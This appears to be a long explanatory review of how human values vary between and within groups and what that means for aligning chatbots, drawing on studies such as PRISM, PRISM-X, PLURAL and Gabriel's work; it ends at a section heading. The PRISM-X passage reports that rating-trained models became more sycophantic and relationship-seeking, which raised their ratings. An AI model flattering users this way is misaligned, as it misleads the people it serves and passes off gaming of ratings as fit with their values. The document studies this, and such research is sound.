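A developer who asked only which answer better protects freedom couldn't tell the three cases apart. Asking only which answer people prefer would miss purely verbal disputes and wouldn't distinguish disputes about facts from disputes about values. Answers to the question about facts are the hardest to interpret, because people may adjust their beliefs to suit their preferences. Felix's main reason for insisting that abuse drives nobody away might be that he doesn't want anyone to remove posts. Rather than accept the annotators' first explanations, the developer would do better to show them both good evidence about who leaves the forum and then ask again which answer they prefer.

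## Do differences lie between groups or between individuals?

Some disagreements between annotators correlate with country, sex or religion. A developer can respond to these by recruiting more people from a neglected group or by training a separate model for it. Other disagreements occur within every group, and training a separate model for each country would not resolve most of them. A developer therefore needs to know how much of the variation lies between groups.

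### Dividing the variance

Variance measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. It divides exactly into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between group averages} + \text{average variance within groups}$$

Suppose two equally large groups rate how important it is to protect people from insult. Ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages differ by 0.4. Each group's average is 0.2 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.2², or 0.04. Adding the variance of 1 within groups gives a total of 1.04, so group membership explains about 4% of the variance. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average gives the higher rating about 61% of the time.

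Even a gap this small can reverse a majority decision. Suppose people want a chatbot to recommend removing an offensive post when their concern about insult exceeds a threshold halfway between the two groups' averages. Then 58% of the higher group want the post removed, but only 42% of the lower group do. If two developers each polled a different group and followed the majority, they would train their chatbots to give opposite advice, even though the groups overlap heavily. The relative difference is larger at the extremes. A member of the higher group is about 2.6 times as likely as a member of the lower group to be more than two standard deviations above the overall average.

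The table shows the same calculation for other gaps.

| Gap between averages, in within-group standard deviations | Variance explained by group | Random member of higher group rates higher | Support for removal in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 56% | 54% and 46% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 61% | 58% and 42% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 68% | 63% and 37% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 76% | 69% and 31% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 92% | 84% and 16% |

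### Values across countries

For most values, countries are near the top of this table. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets that measure values in different ways: ratings from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries; answers from representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries; and World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. On average, country accounted for a little over 10% of the variance in people's ratings. The share was higher for conformity, tradition and security, and lower for universalism, benevolence, stimulation and self-direction.

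Fischer and Schwartz conclude that there is more consensus than disagreement across countries, and they reject strong claims that culture determines values. Conformity was the only value that seemed likely to be shared within a culture. They also ruled out two other explanations for their results: that people in some countries use rating scales differently, and that people compare themselves with their neighbours.

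The 10% is a share of all the variation in the ratings, including error and passing moods, so it understates how much country contributes to lasting differences. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* analyzed ratings that 10,860 people gave their values repeatedly over 11 years. Between 45% and 59% of the variance lay between people, depending on the value, and the rest lay within the same person over time. If about half of the variance within every country is similarly short-lived, country would account for about 18% of the lasting differences, still leaving most of them within countries. This estimate is rough because it applies Dutch results to the whole world and because some of the change over 11 years was probably real.

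Hanel and colleagues report in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* that the examples people give of values also differed more within countries than between them in most cases.

Researchers who study moral foundations, which are basic moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, put more emphasis on differences between countries. Psychologists writing in La Nación summarise earlier work by Atari, who also led the 25-population study that separated equality from proportionality. They report that Western societies tend to give more weight to individual rights and care, while several non-Western societies give relatively more to purity, which includes ideas such as treating the body as a temple. This is compatible with Fischer and Schwartz's results, because country averages can differ even when most of the variance is within countries. The two sets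 of results are also partly consistent about which values differ most between countries, since purity has more in common with tradition and conformity than with self-direction.

National averages can't show how much two populations' values overlap. *Worldwide divergence of values*, a study of 76 countries, measures the spread of country averages separately from the spread of answers within each country.

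### Different groups rating the same chatbot responses

People may divide differently when they answer a survey about their values than when they rate a chatbot's responses. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The researchers drew every response from the same set, so differences between groups could not arise because people chose different topics, as they could in PRISM. They generated the responses with a language model that had no safety filtering, to make sure some were offensive.

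Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated the responses as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them as 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did.

These percentages probably make the differences sound larger than they are. Ali and colleagues used a statistical model that predicts the odds of a rating falling in a higher category, so the figures are most likely changes in odds. If half of women called a response toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that 45% of men did. If so, even the age gap, the largest of the four, is less than 0.3 within-group standard deviations, and age would explain about 2% of the variance between two equal groups. A study with more than a thousand participants can easily detect an effect of that size.

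Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. The disagreement could reflect lasting personal differences or error, and five responses per person are too few to distinguish the two.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group. They also varied technical choices, such as the rating scale and the method for combining conflicting ratings. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. The table shows how much better the first option in each pair did.

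| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Female or male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or two options | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO, another training method | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| All ratings or unanimous ones only | Toxicity | 0.203 |

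Whose ratings the models learned from mattered less than most of the technical choices, and about as much as the choice of scale. A developer who recruits a balanced panel could therefore lose more by taking a majority vote than they gained by balancing the panel.

GPT-4o-mini scored the models by its own standard of emotional awareness, and a model trained on liberals' ratings may have scored higher because liberals' standard is closer to GPT-4o-mini's. The scores therefore don't show that liberals or White people are better judges of emotional awareness. The researchers found 85% agreement between these scores and those of human experts, but experts have their own standards too.

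Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but their results support a narrower conclusion. Averaging the ratings of each response reduced toxicity by 0.229, even though it also removes the record of who disagreed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recording that a response was somewhat toxic, which an average does and a majority vote often doesn't. Keeping only unanimous ratings also leaves far less training data, because raters disagreed at least slightly about 85% of the responses.

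### Data from more countries

Two countries are too few to show how the world's users differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced Community Alignment, a larger dataset of comparisons in several languages from about 3,500 annotators in five countries. According to Ali and colleagues, the work behind the dataset found that 21 leading language models varied much less in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries did.

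That lack of variety can hide differences between groups and between individuals. If a user asks whether to move away from ageing parents for a job, and all of a model's answers favour the job, an annotator who puts family first can only choose the best-written argument for leaving. Annotators will then seem to agree more than they do, both within and between countries. Community Alignment therefore proposes ways of sampling answers that differ more from one another.

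In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) object that preferences between ordinary chatbot answers still don't isolate the values behind them. They started with a values survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries, which used nationally representative samples, and chose 100 people from each of 20 countries to match the national population by age, sex and education. They kept only questions about what people ought to do, not those about personal habits or the state of the world. Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response the person would be expected to prefer and one they would be expected to reject. This produced about 500,000 artificial comparisons.

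To test whether survey answers differed between countries, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to guess a person's country from all of their answers. It was right 89.4% of the time for five countries, compared with 20% by chance. With artificial comparisons made from the answers, it was right 78.0% of the time, so the comparisons kept most of the information about country.

A program can guess a person's country well, even though country explains only about a tenth of the variance in values, because it uses many answers at once. Suppose two groups differ by 0.4 standard deviations on every question, and answers to different questions are unrelated within each group. From one answer, we would guess a person's group correctly 58% of the time. From the average of 25 answers, whose random variation is a fifth as large, we would be right 84% of the time. But if we knew only the person's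 group, we would still be right just 58% of the time when guessing whether their answer to any one question falls above or below the midpoint between the group averages.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked that people from the same country still differed from one another in the artificial data. The distances between people had nearly the same distribution as in the survey. However, the researchers used DPO to train one model per country on that country's pooled comparisons, so each model learned a single ranking for everyone in the country.

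In one test, this training brought models up to 27.7% closer to a country's cultural profile than the alternatives did. The profiles came from a survey of middle managers, who may not share the values of the rest of their country. In a second test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared responses to the dilemmas on which the models differed most. They judged the trained models' responses to be more typical of values commonly held in their country. People may not want the answers they consider typical, so this test can't show whether users in these countries would be happier with the trained models.

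### Predicting individuals from demographic labels

Researchers have also tested whether knowing someone's age, sex or ethnicity helps to predict their judgments. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski and colleagues trained models to predict how individual annotators would rate the toxicity of text. Adding components for the annotators' demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. The fallacy in the title is to assume that what holds for a group's average holds for its members.

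Orlikowski and colleagues tried again with newer language models on five kinds of judgment in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). This time, training with demographic details improved predictions, but largely because the models learned the habits of particular annotators. A combination of attributes can be so rare in a dataset that it identifies one person. A developer could therefore mistake one older woman's judgments of insults for those of older women in general.

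Sorensen and colleagues' work on value profiles supports the same conclusion, except that party affiliation helped a lot with American opinion surveys. That makes sense because party affiliation, unlike age, is a choice people make partly based on the party's opinions. A label is therefore more useful when it is closely related to the question.

### A language model's guess about a country

Developers who lack data from a country might ask a language model what people there think. Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari tested such guesses in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used a survey in which 90,802 people in 48 countries rated moral statements from 1 to 5. They then asked several versions of OpenAI's GPT models to rate the same statements the way the average person in each country would.

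The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and that the models rated equality and purity too low in most countries. The researchers asked the models each question ten times, but repetition can't correct a consistent error, such as underestimating how much Moroccans care about purity.

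Zewail and colleagues looked for other explanations. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, questioned the models in the same languages, and got similar results. They also found the pattern with a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. The survey still has weaknesses. People answered online, so they may have been more educated or globally connected than others in their countries. If people in some countries also tend to agree with whatever they read, a model could seem to underestimate their moral concern when it didn't.

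The researchers questioned these models in 2024, and they say in La Nación that it isn't clear whether newer models make the same errors. Other work suggests that the problem has not gone away:

- *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with two international surveys. The best models matched the surveys closely overall, but models did worse for non-Western regions.
- *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test in 107 countries, in which prompting a model to take a country's perspective reduced its bias for 71% to 81% of the countries and failed for the rest.
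- Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgments changed with the language of the question but still matched Western, rich and democratic countries best.

Newer models' own answers lean the same way. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 advanced models. All but one fell on the tolerance and self-expression side of the survey's cultural map, and the exception was trained only on texts published before 1931. None reflected the values of Latin American or African countries. A model can give one view in its own answers and still describe another accurately, so this isn't direct evidence about its guesses, but it shows which outlook the models start from.

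A developer who relies on a model's guess can't tell when it is wrong without surveying the people it describes, and the guess was meant to avoid the cost of that survey. Even a perfect guess about a country's average would leave out most of the variation among its people.

### Using group data for decisions about groups

Group data are most useful for choosing annotators. If the two groups that differ by 0.4 standard deviations wanted a post removed at a slightly lower level of concern than before, 60% of the higher group and 44% of the lower group could want it removed, or 52% of the whole population. If a developer then recruits 80% of the panel from the lower group, only 47% of the panel will want removal, and the chatbot will learn the answer held by a minority of the population. The developer can prevent this by balancing the panel, although group membership is a weak guide to any one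 annotator's answer. Group data can also reveal that a model serves one group badly, as the pooled reward model did in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment.

Group differences are much less useful for tailoring answers. In the original example, half of all users want the post removed, so a single answer would suit 50% of them, while separate answers for the two groups would suit 58%. If the developer asked each user, the chatbot could suit nearly all of them, except those who don't know what they want or change their minds. The gain from separate answers would be larger for conformity or purity than for most other values. It would disappear in a country where half the people strongly want removal and the other half strongly oppose it, because nobody there holds the average view.

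A developer can combine the two sources of information by starting from the group's average and moving towards the user's own answers as they accumulate:

$$\text{estimate} = R \times \text{user's average} + (1 - R) \times \text{group's average}$$

Here $R$ is the reliability of the user's average within the group, which rises with the number of answers. Suppose a user comes from a country where concern about insult averages 4 out of 7, but the user's own answers average 6. With the reliabilities from the earlier example (0.56 for five answers and 0.83 for twenty), the estimate is 4 before the user answers any questions, 5.1 after five answers and 5.7 after twenty.

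## Do stated preferences match what people reward?

A developer can ask users what they care about instead of inferring it from their ratings or nationality. Many chatbots already let people write standing instructions, which takes much less effort than rating dozens of answers. But people may state one set of priorities and then reward answers for something else. The preferences implied by their ratings and choices are called revealed preferences. If these differ from the stated preferences, a developer needs to know why before training on either.

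### Comparing a statement with a rating

People state how important a quality is on one scale and rate whole answers on another, so researchers can't compare the two numbers directly. They first estimate how much weight each person's ratings give to the quality. If someone's ratings rise by 3 points when an answer is one standard deviation more creative than the other answers to the same question, that person's weight on creativity is 3. The researchers then test whether the weight is higher among people who said that creativity mattered more to them:

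$$\text{weight} = a + b \times \text{stated importance}$$

Suppose three people's stated importance for creativity is −1, 0 and +1 standard deviations from the average. If their weights on creativity are 1, 2 and 3, $b$ is 1, and those who say creativity matters more to them also reward it more in their ratings. If all three weights are 2, $b$ is 0, and the three reward creativity equally, however important they say it is.

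A $b$ near 0 may mean that people don't know what sways them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgments and often report a plausible theory instead. But $b$ will also be near 0 if the researchers measured creativity badly.

Random error can hide a relationship too. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. A standard formula gives the effect on a correlation:

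$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Measurement error lowers the observed correlation between stated importance and weight because it makes each measure vary more without making the two vary together. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6. If the survey answers have a reliability of 0.7 and the estimated weights 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.35. Taken at face value, this would mean that stated importance explains 13% of the variation in weights, when the true figure is 36%.

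Weights estimated from real ratings can be far less reliable than that. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu split each PRISM participant's conversations into two random halves, the weights from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.02. This implies a reliability of about 0.04 for all of a participant's conversations together, so a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.10. The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves.

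Researchers can reduce the problem by estimating $b$ from everyone's ratings at once. Random error in the ratings then makes $b$ less certain but doesn't pull it towards 0. Error in the survey answers or a poor measure of the quality still pulls $b$ towards 0.

### Stated priorities in PRISM

Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated $b$ this way for 1,396 PRISM participants, using their survey answers and their ratings of 29,347 responses at the start of conversations. Nearly everyone had said that factual and helpful answers were very important, so the researchers used relative priorities, meaning how far a person's score for each quality was above or below that person's average.

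The researchers measured twelve features of each response's text. Seven were meant as proxies for qualities the survey asked about, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content and the number of cautious phrases for safety. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length, formatting and refusals.

Length had the strongest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher out of 100, with the other features held constant. Ratings were 3.69 points higher for relevance to the question and 1.93 points higher for lists and headings, but 2.14 points lower for refusals and reminders that the model is an AI. Ratings were only 0.05 points higher for cautious phrases, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

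Stated priorities hardly predicted the weights on the seven matching features. The average $b$ was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). This is poor evidence that people don't know what they want, because most of the text measures barely matched participants' own impressions. The density of numbers and names, which can be high even when the facts are wrong, had an association of only 0.01 with how factual participants found a response. The association between cautious phrases and how safe participants found a response was −0.01.

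The results changed when the researchers measured qualities by what people perceived. For each of the 21 language models, they averaged the scores that half of the participants had given their chosen responses on the same seven qualities. They then tested whether the other half's priorities matched their ratings, and the average $b$ rose to 0.93. So people who cared relatively more about safety tended to give relatively higher ratings to models that other people found safe. When the researchers instead paired priorities for one quality with the models' scores on another, the average fell to −0.06.

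The match may be better partly because an average of many people's impressions contains less random error than a text measure. The models' scores on different qualities were also highly correlated (0.92 on average), so the result depends on fairly small differences among 21 models. It is still evidence that stated priorities carry some information about what people reward, since random priorities would not have matched the right qualities.

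However, the match was weak for the quality closest to this subject, whether a response "reflects my values or cultural perspectives". In an analysis of all the measures together, $b$ was 1.50 for helpfulness but only 0.17 for values, with a standard error of 0.29. Differences in people's values could explain this, because a model that reflects other people's values may not reflect yours. It could also be that people who said they cared about values ignored them when rating. Many ratings may have had little to do with values. When participants could talk about anything, they marked values as not applicable to their choice 21% of the time, compared with 1% for helpfulness.

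### Requests for shorter answers

People predicted their own ratings better when they talked about something concrete. Participants could write comments after each conversation, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer responses in these comments. They found that 7% of participants asked for shorter responses at least once and 24% asked for longer ones at least once.

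Participants who asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Someone who asked in all their other conversations would give length an estimated 6 or so points less weight than someone who never mentioned it, enough to cancel the average reward for a longer response. The link was weaker but still clear in an analysis of only the comments from earlier conversations, so participants weren't just explaining ratings they had already given. The rules for detecting these requests missed roughly four in five of those a human reader found. Comments had no detectable link with ratings in the same conversation.

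Participants' relative priorities among the seven survey qualities did not predict how much weight they put on length. Developers who want to know how long answers should be therefore need to ask about length, because "helpful" could mean brief to one person and thorough to another. Specific questions might also work better for values. Asking whether a chatbot should give a teenager the address of an abortion clinic would probably reveal more about the answer a person wants than asking how much they value autonomy. But PRISM can't confirm this, because the finding is about length, which is a matter of style.

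### Predicting a person's next choice

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also tested whether information about a person helped predict which of two responses that person would rate higher in a new conversation. A pooled model predicted 65.8% of pairs correctly.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's taste for particular language models | +0.13 |
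| Add similarity to the person's written wishes for AI | +0.06 |
| Add stated priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Replace it with a stronger pooled model | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. The stronger pooled model, which could represent more complicated patterns in the responses, gained one more correct prediction in 90 pairs without using any personal information.

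People still seemed to differ in how much weight they gave to length. On a common scale, the average weight was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. A second method that relied on fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that these differences exist, but simulations supported the first method.

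It was difficult to identify those people from about six conversations each. Even in simulations where people differed as much as estimated, the weights on length estimated from each half of a person's conversations had a correlation of only 0.044. By the formula for the reliability of an average, it would take roughly 150 such conversations to estimate one person's weight on length with a reliability of 0.7. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could reach that number within months, but participants in a one-hour study cannot.

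### Personalised models two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back two years later to find out whether people would prefer a model trained for them. 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic version of Meta's Llama. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings with a learned code for each user. The fourth received a written description of the user in its instructions.

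| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with generic model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The first column shows how often participants chose each model after seeing one response from each, where chance would give 25%. The ratings, out of 100, and the hypothetical prices came after longer conversations. Pooled training achieved about three quarters of the rating gain from personalised training. The remaining 1.46-point difference was statistically significant, but after a full conversation people did not rank either model first significantly more often than the other. Of the opening choices that went to one of these two models, 53% went to the personalised one.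 The written descriptions may have done badly partly because they led to shorter responses, and Kirk and colleagues caution that the descriptions might work better with larger models.

Participants' own inconsistency limits how well any model could do. Kirk and colleagues compared how each person ranked the four conversations with the order implied by that person's ratings. The two orders had the same favourite 68.8% of the time. Their average Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) was 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. People gave the ratings and rankings in the same sitting, so the figures don't show how much their preferences would change over days or weeks.

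This baseline also helps in judging simulations of people. When GPT-4o played the part of each participant and ranked the same conversations, it picked that person's favourite 40.1% of the time, with a tau of 0.22. Its overall ranking of the four models was nearly right, except that it put pooled training slightly ahead of personalised training. A developer who relied on simulated users could therefore learn which model is popular but not much about what any one person wants.

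Training on ratings also made the models more flattering. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored their responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise), 0.63 points higher on trying to form a relationship with the user, and 0.46 points higher on specificity. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. By a rough calculation, sycophancy would account for about 1 of the 7 points by which the trained models beat the other two on average. A developer could easily mistake that gain for a better fit with users' values.

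### Why a small gain does not show shared values

The PRISM-X results suggest that training on everybody's ratings serves most people better than a generic model does. But they aren't good evidence that people share values, even though personalised training adds so little.

The personalised model had little data to learn from, because the original dataset contains only about 49 scored responses per participant. Suppose values determine the choice in one comparison in ten, and that on those comparisons users form two equal and firmly opposed camps. A pooled model would get half of those comparisons right. A model given every user's camp would get them all right, which would raise overall accuracy by only 5 percentage points. If short histories allowed a model to identify a user's camp just 55% of the time, the gain would be half a percentage point.

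Most of what the models learned may have been style. In PRISM-X, each extra 100 characters in an opening response raised the odds that a participant would choose it by 57%. Adjusting for length removed much of the advantage that pooled training had over the generic model. The personalised model kept a significant advantage, so it had probably learned something besides length, though that could have been a preferred tone.

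A pooled model can also adapt to people without knowing who they are. Kirk and colleagues suggest that participants may have returned to similar topics in a similar style, so the pooled model could fit its response to the person asking based on the question. Sycophancy would make this easier. If one user defends strict immigration controls and another attacks them, a model that agrees with each will please both. Personalisation would then add little, even though the users want opposite immigration policies.

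### What participants asked for in their own words

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) classified the values expressed in the instructions that all 1,500 PRISM participants had written for an AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendliness or care (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%).

Even the people who asked for truth did not all want the same answers. Some wanted the model to present all sides so they could decide for themselves. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a few wanted the model to say unpopular things regardless of political correctness. On a question where most experts agree and a vocal minority doesn't, these three groups could each prefer a different response.

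Other requests conflicted. About 15% of participants mentioned how human an AI should seem. Of these, 57% wanted it to be more human-like and 33% objected, some because they found it creepy or feared it would replace human relationships. About 11% mentioned limits on what an AI may say, and of these 65% wanted such limits and 23% opposed them. Many people also attached conditions to their wishes that a rating of one response doesn't reveal, for example by rejecting abusive language unless the user asked for it.

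These percentages include only what came to mind, not everything people wanted. Only half mentioned truth, although nearly everyone had rated factual answers as very important. The coding also required judgment, and two human coders agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49).

People's stated preferences seem fairly stable. When PRISM-X showed returning participants what they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Some may have agreed out of politeness or to seem consistent. But fewer than half edited their text when given the chance, and most of the changes were small.

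Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 random conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the participant picked the response with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how common this is. But many of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author, so someone who wants the truth can still reward a false answer without realizing it is false.

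### Points and motives in a Dutch survey

Researchers can also collect a choice and the reason for it at the same time. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies and could write a motive for each policy they supported. Annotators identified the values in these motives, and the researchers worked with the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

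To rank a person's values from points alone, the researchers first made a table of the values each policy supports, based on what participants as a whole had written. A value's score is the sum of the points the person gave to policies that support it. In one example, a participant gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. The first three policies and the last support cooperation, so it scores 80. Cost-effectiveness scores 100, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30.

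This method is flawed because the table links cost-effectiveness to all six policies. Cost-effectiveness always scores 100 however people divide their points, so everyone appears to value it most.

The researchers used the written motives to correct such results. If a motive mentioned a lower-ranked value but not a higher-ranked one, they assumed the higher-ranked value was not the person's reason for supporting that policy. Suppose the participant gave 30 points to the third policy, which leaves energy to the market, and explained only that companies and residents could work together. The method removes the link between that policy and cost-effectiveness, so cost-effectiveness drops to 70 and cooperation, still at 80, moves into first place.

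The method has two further rules, one for conflicting motives and one for ties. If a person supports one policy because of leadership and another because of self-determination, for example, the method removes self-determination from the first policy and leadership from the second. If two values have equal scores and the person mentioned only one, the method ranks that one higher.

To test the rankings, two people who knew the survey read participants' points and motives and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. Where the judges agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as points alone did. But the judges agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, with a kappa of 0.247. They had read the motives, so a method that gives priority to motives was likely to match them. A ranking that only counted the values in the motives did almost as well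 as the combined one, which suggests that the points added little to the judges' view. Liscio and colleagues say the best check would be to ask the participants themselves.

They also tested a way to choose whom to ask. It selected the participants whose points gave a ranking most different from the one their motives gave. It then corrected the software's reading of those motives using the annotators' labels, which stood in for a real conversation. This worked no better than selecting people at random. The method tended to pick people who had written very little, so the apparent conflict often came from missing information.

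### When a statement and a choice conflict

When people's stated motives conflict with the points they assign, Liscio and colleagues give priority to the motives. They follow Samuel Scheffler's argument that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If someone thinks carefully about a choice, their explanation should therefore include the values behind it. On this view, a person who supports solar subsidies only to save money doesn't show that they care about the climate, even though the policy would help it.

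The PRISM evidence also gives a practical reason to trust stated preferences. Raters reward length and flattery, and sometimes errors they fail to notice. Almost nobody would ask a chatbot to mislead them, so a high rating for a convincing mistake probably doesn't show that the person values being misled.

One reason to trust people's choices over their statements is that choosing between two answers forces a trade-off, whereas a person can call accuracy, safety and creativity all very important without giving up one for another. In statements, people may describe the values they would like to have, or invent a reason for a choice afterwards. Choices can also show that a general statement was badly worded. For example, someone who asks for "honest criticism" may consistently reject harsh answers because they wanted criticism that would help them improve.

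This argument is stronger for choices with real consequences than for ratings in a study. PRISM participants lost nothing by giving a bad answer 90 points, and the prices in PRISM-X were hypothetical. Even without real consequences, people's ratings often didn't match their behavior. The model they wrote to first, or most, was their highest-rated model only about 30% to 39% of the time.

When people's statements and choices conflict, which is the better guide depends on the case. If a person unknowingly rewarded something, such as a hidden factual error, their statement is the better guide. If their statement is too vague, such as a request for "helpful" responses, their choices can supply the detail. The hardest conflicts arise when people understand both options but repeatedly choose against what they say they want. It is doubtful that a principle is a value if it never affects a person's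 choices, or that a habit is one if the person would give it up after thinking about it.

Suppose a user writes that a chatbot should challenge their opinions, then gives higher ratings to answers that agree with them. They may enjoy flattery against their better judgment, or the challenges may have been badly argued. A developer could test this by asking the user to rate challenging and agreeing answers of equal length and quality. The developer could then show the user the pattern in their ratings and ask whether the chatbot should follow those ratings or their stated preference. Asking again a few weeks later would help show whether that choice is stable.

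## What should an AI be aligned to if values vary?

Suppose a developer has repeated the questions, checked what people mean by "freedom", and still finds that 60% of users want a chatbot to argue for leaving offensive posts up, while 40% want it to argue for removing them. That split doesn't determine whether the chatbot should follow the majority, explain both positions, take whichever side each user prefers, or apply a principle such as a right to free expression.

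Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that more data would not settle what an AI should be aligned to. We can't work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do or believe, because they may be mistaken even when they all agree. A developer who tries to avoid moral questions by learning from behaviour still has to decide whose behaviour to learn from, and whether to leave out people who are cruel or fanatical.

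Evidence about disagreement is still useful because it shows who would lose out under each choice, and how much. If most of the 40% would change their answer next week, the developer has little reason to build anything special for them. If both sides would be content with a third answer, following the majority would disappoint people needlessly.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

One response to moral disagreement is to look for the correct moral theory and build it into the AI. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, doubts that this would work. The leading Western theories either have implications that most people find badly wrong in some situations or are too vague to guide action. Even if somebody found the truth, they probably couldn't convince everyone by evidence and reasoning alone. The philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. An AI built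 on one moral doctrine would impose it on people who had good reasons to reject it, and if the AI were powerful, this could become a form of domination.

Gabriel concludes that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse while still disagreeing about morality, and he considers three ways to look for them.

The first approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people accept for different reasons. One person may oppose torture because human life is sacred, another because the state has a contract with its citizens, and a third because torture causes suffering. Gabriel thinks human rights are the best candidate for such a consensus worldwide. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, so they give an AI little guidance beyond what to avoid. Rights to goods such as healthcare would give more guidance but have less support.

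People can also appear to agree because they use the same words to mean different things. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that the documents converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and whom they applied to. Some people think fairness requires only that an AI system be free of harmful bias, while others think it also covers who gains and who loses from the technology.

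The second way is to ask what people would choose from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own moral beliefs or position in society, so nobody can tailor the rules to suit themselves. Gabriel expects that people would choose safe AI and, more tentatively, that they would want humans to keep some control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

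The third option is to combine people's actual views by a fair procedure, which is the subject of social choice theory. No procedure has all the properties we would like. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever answer the developer picks, a majority prefers another one. Gabriel points to theorems, starting with Kenneth Arrow's, which prove that any consistent way of combining individual rankings into one will violate some very mild requirement.

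### Covering views, following a view and matching shares

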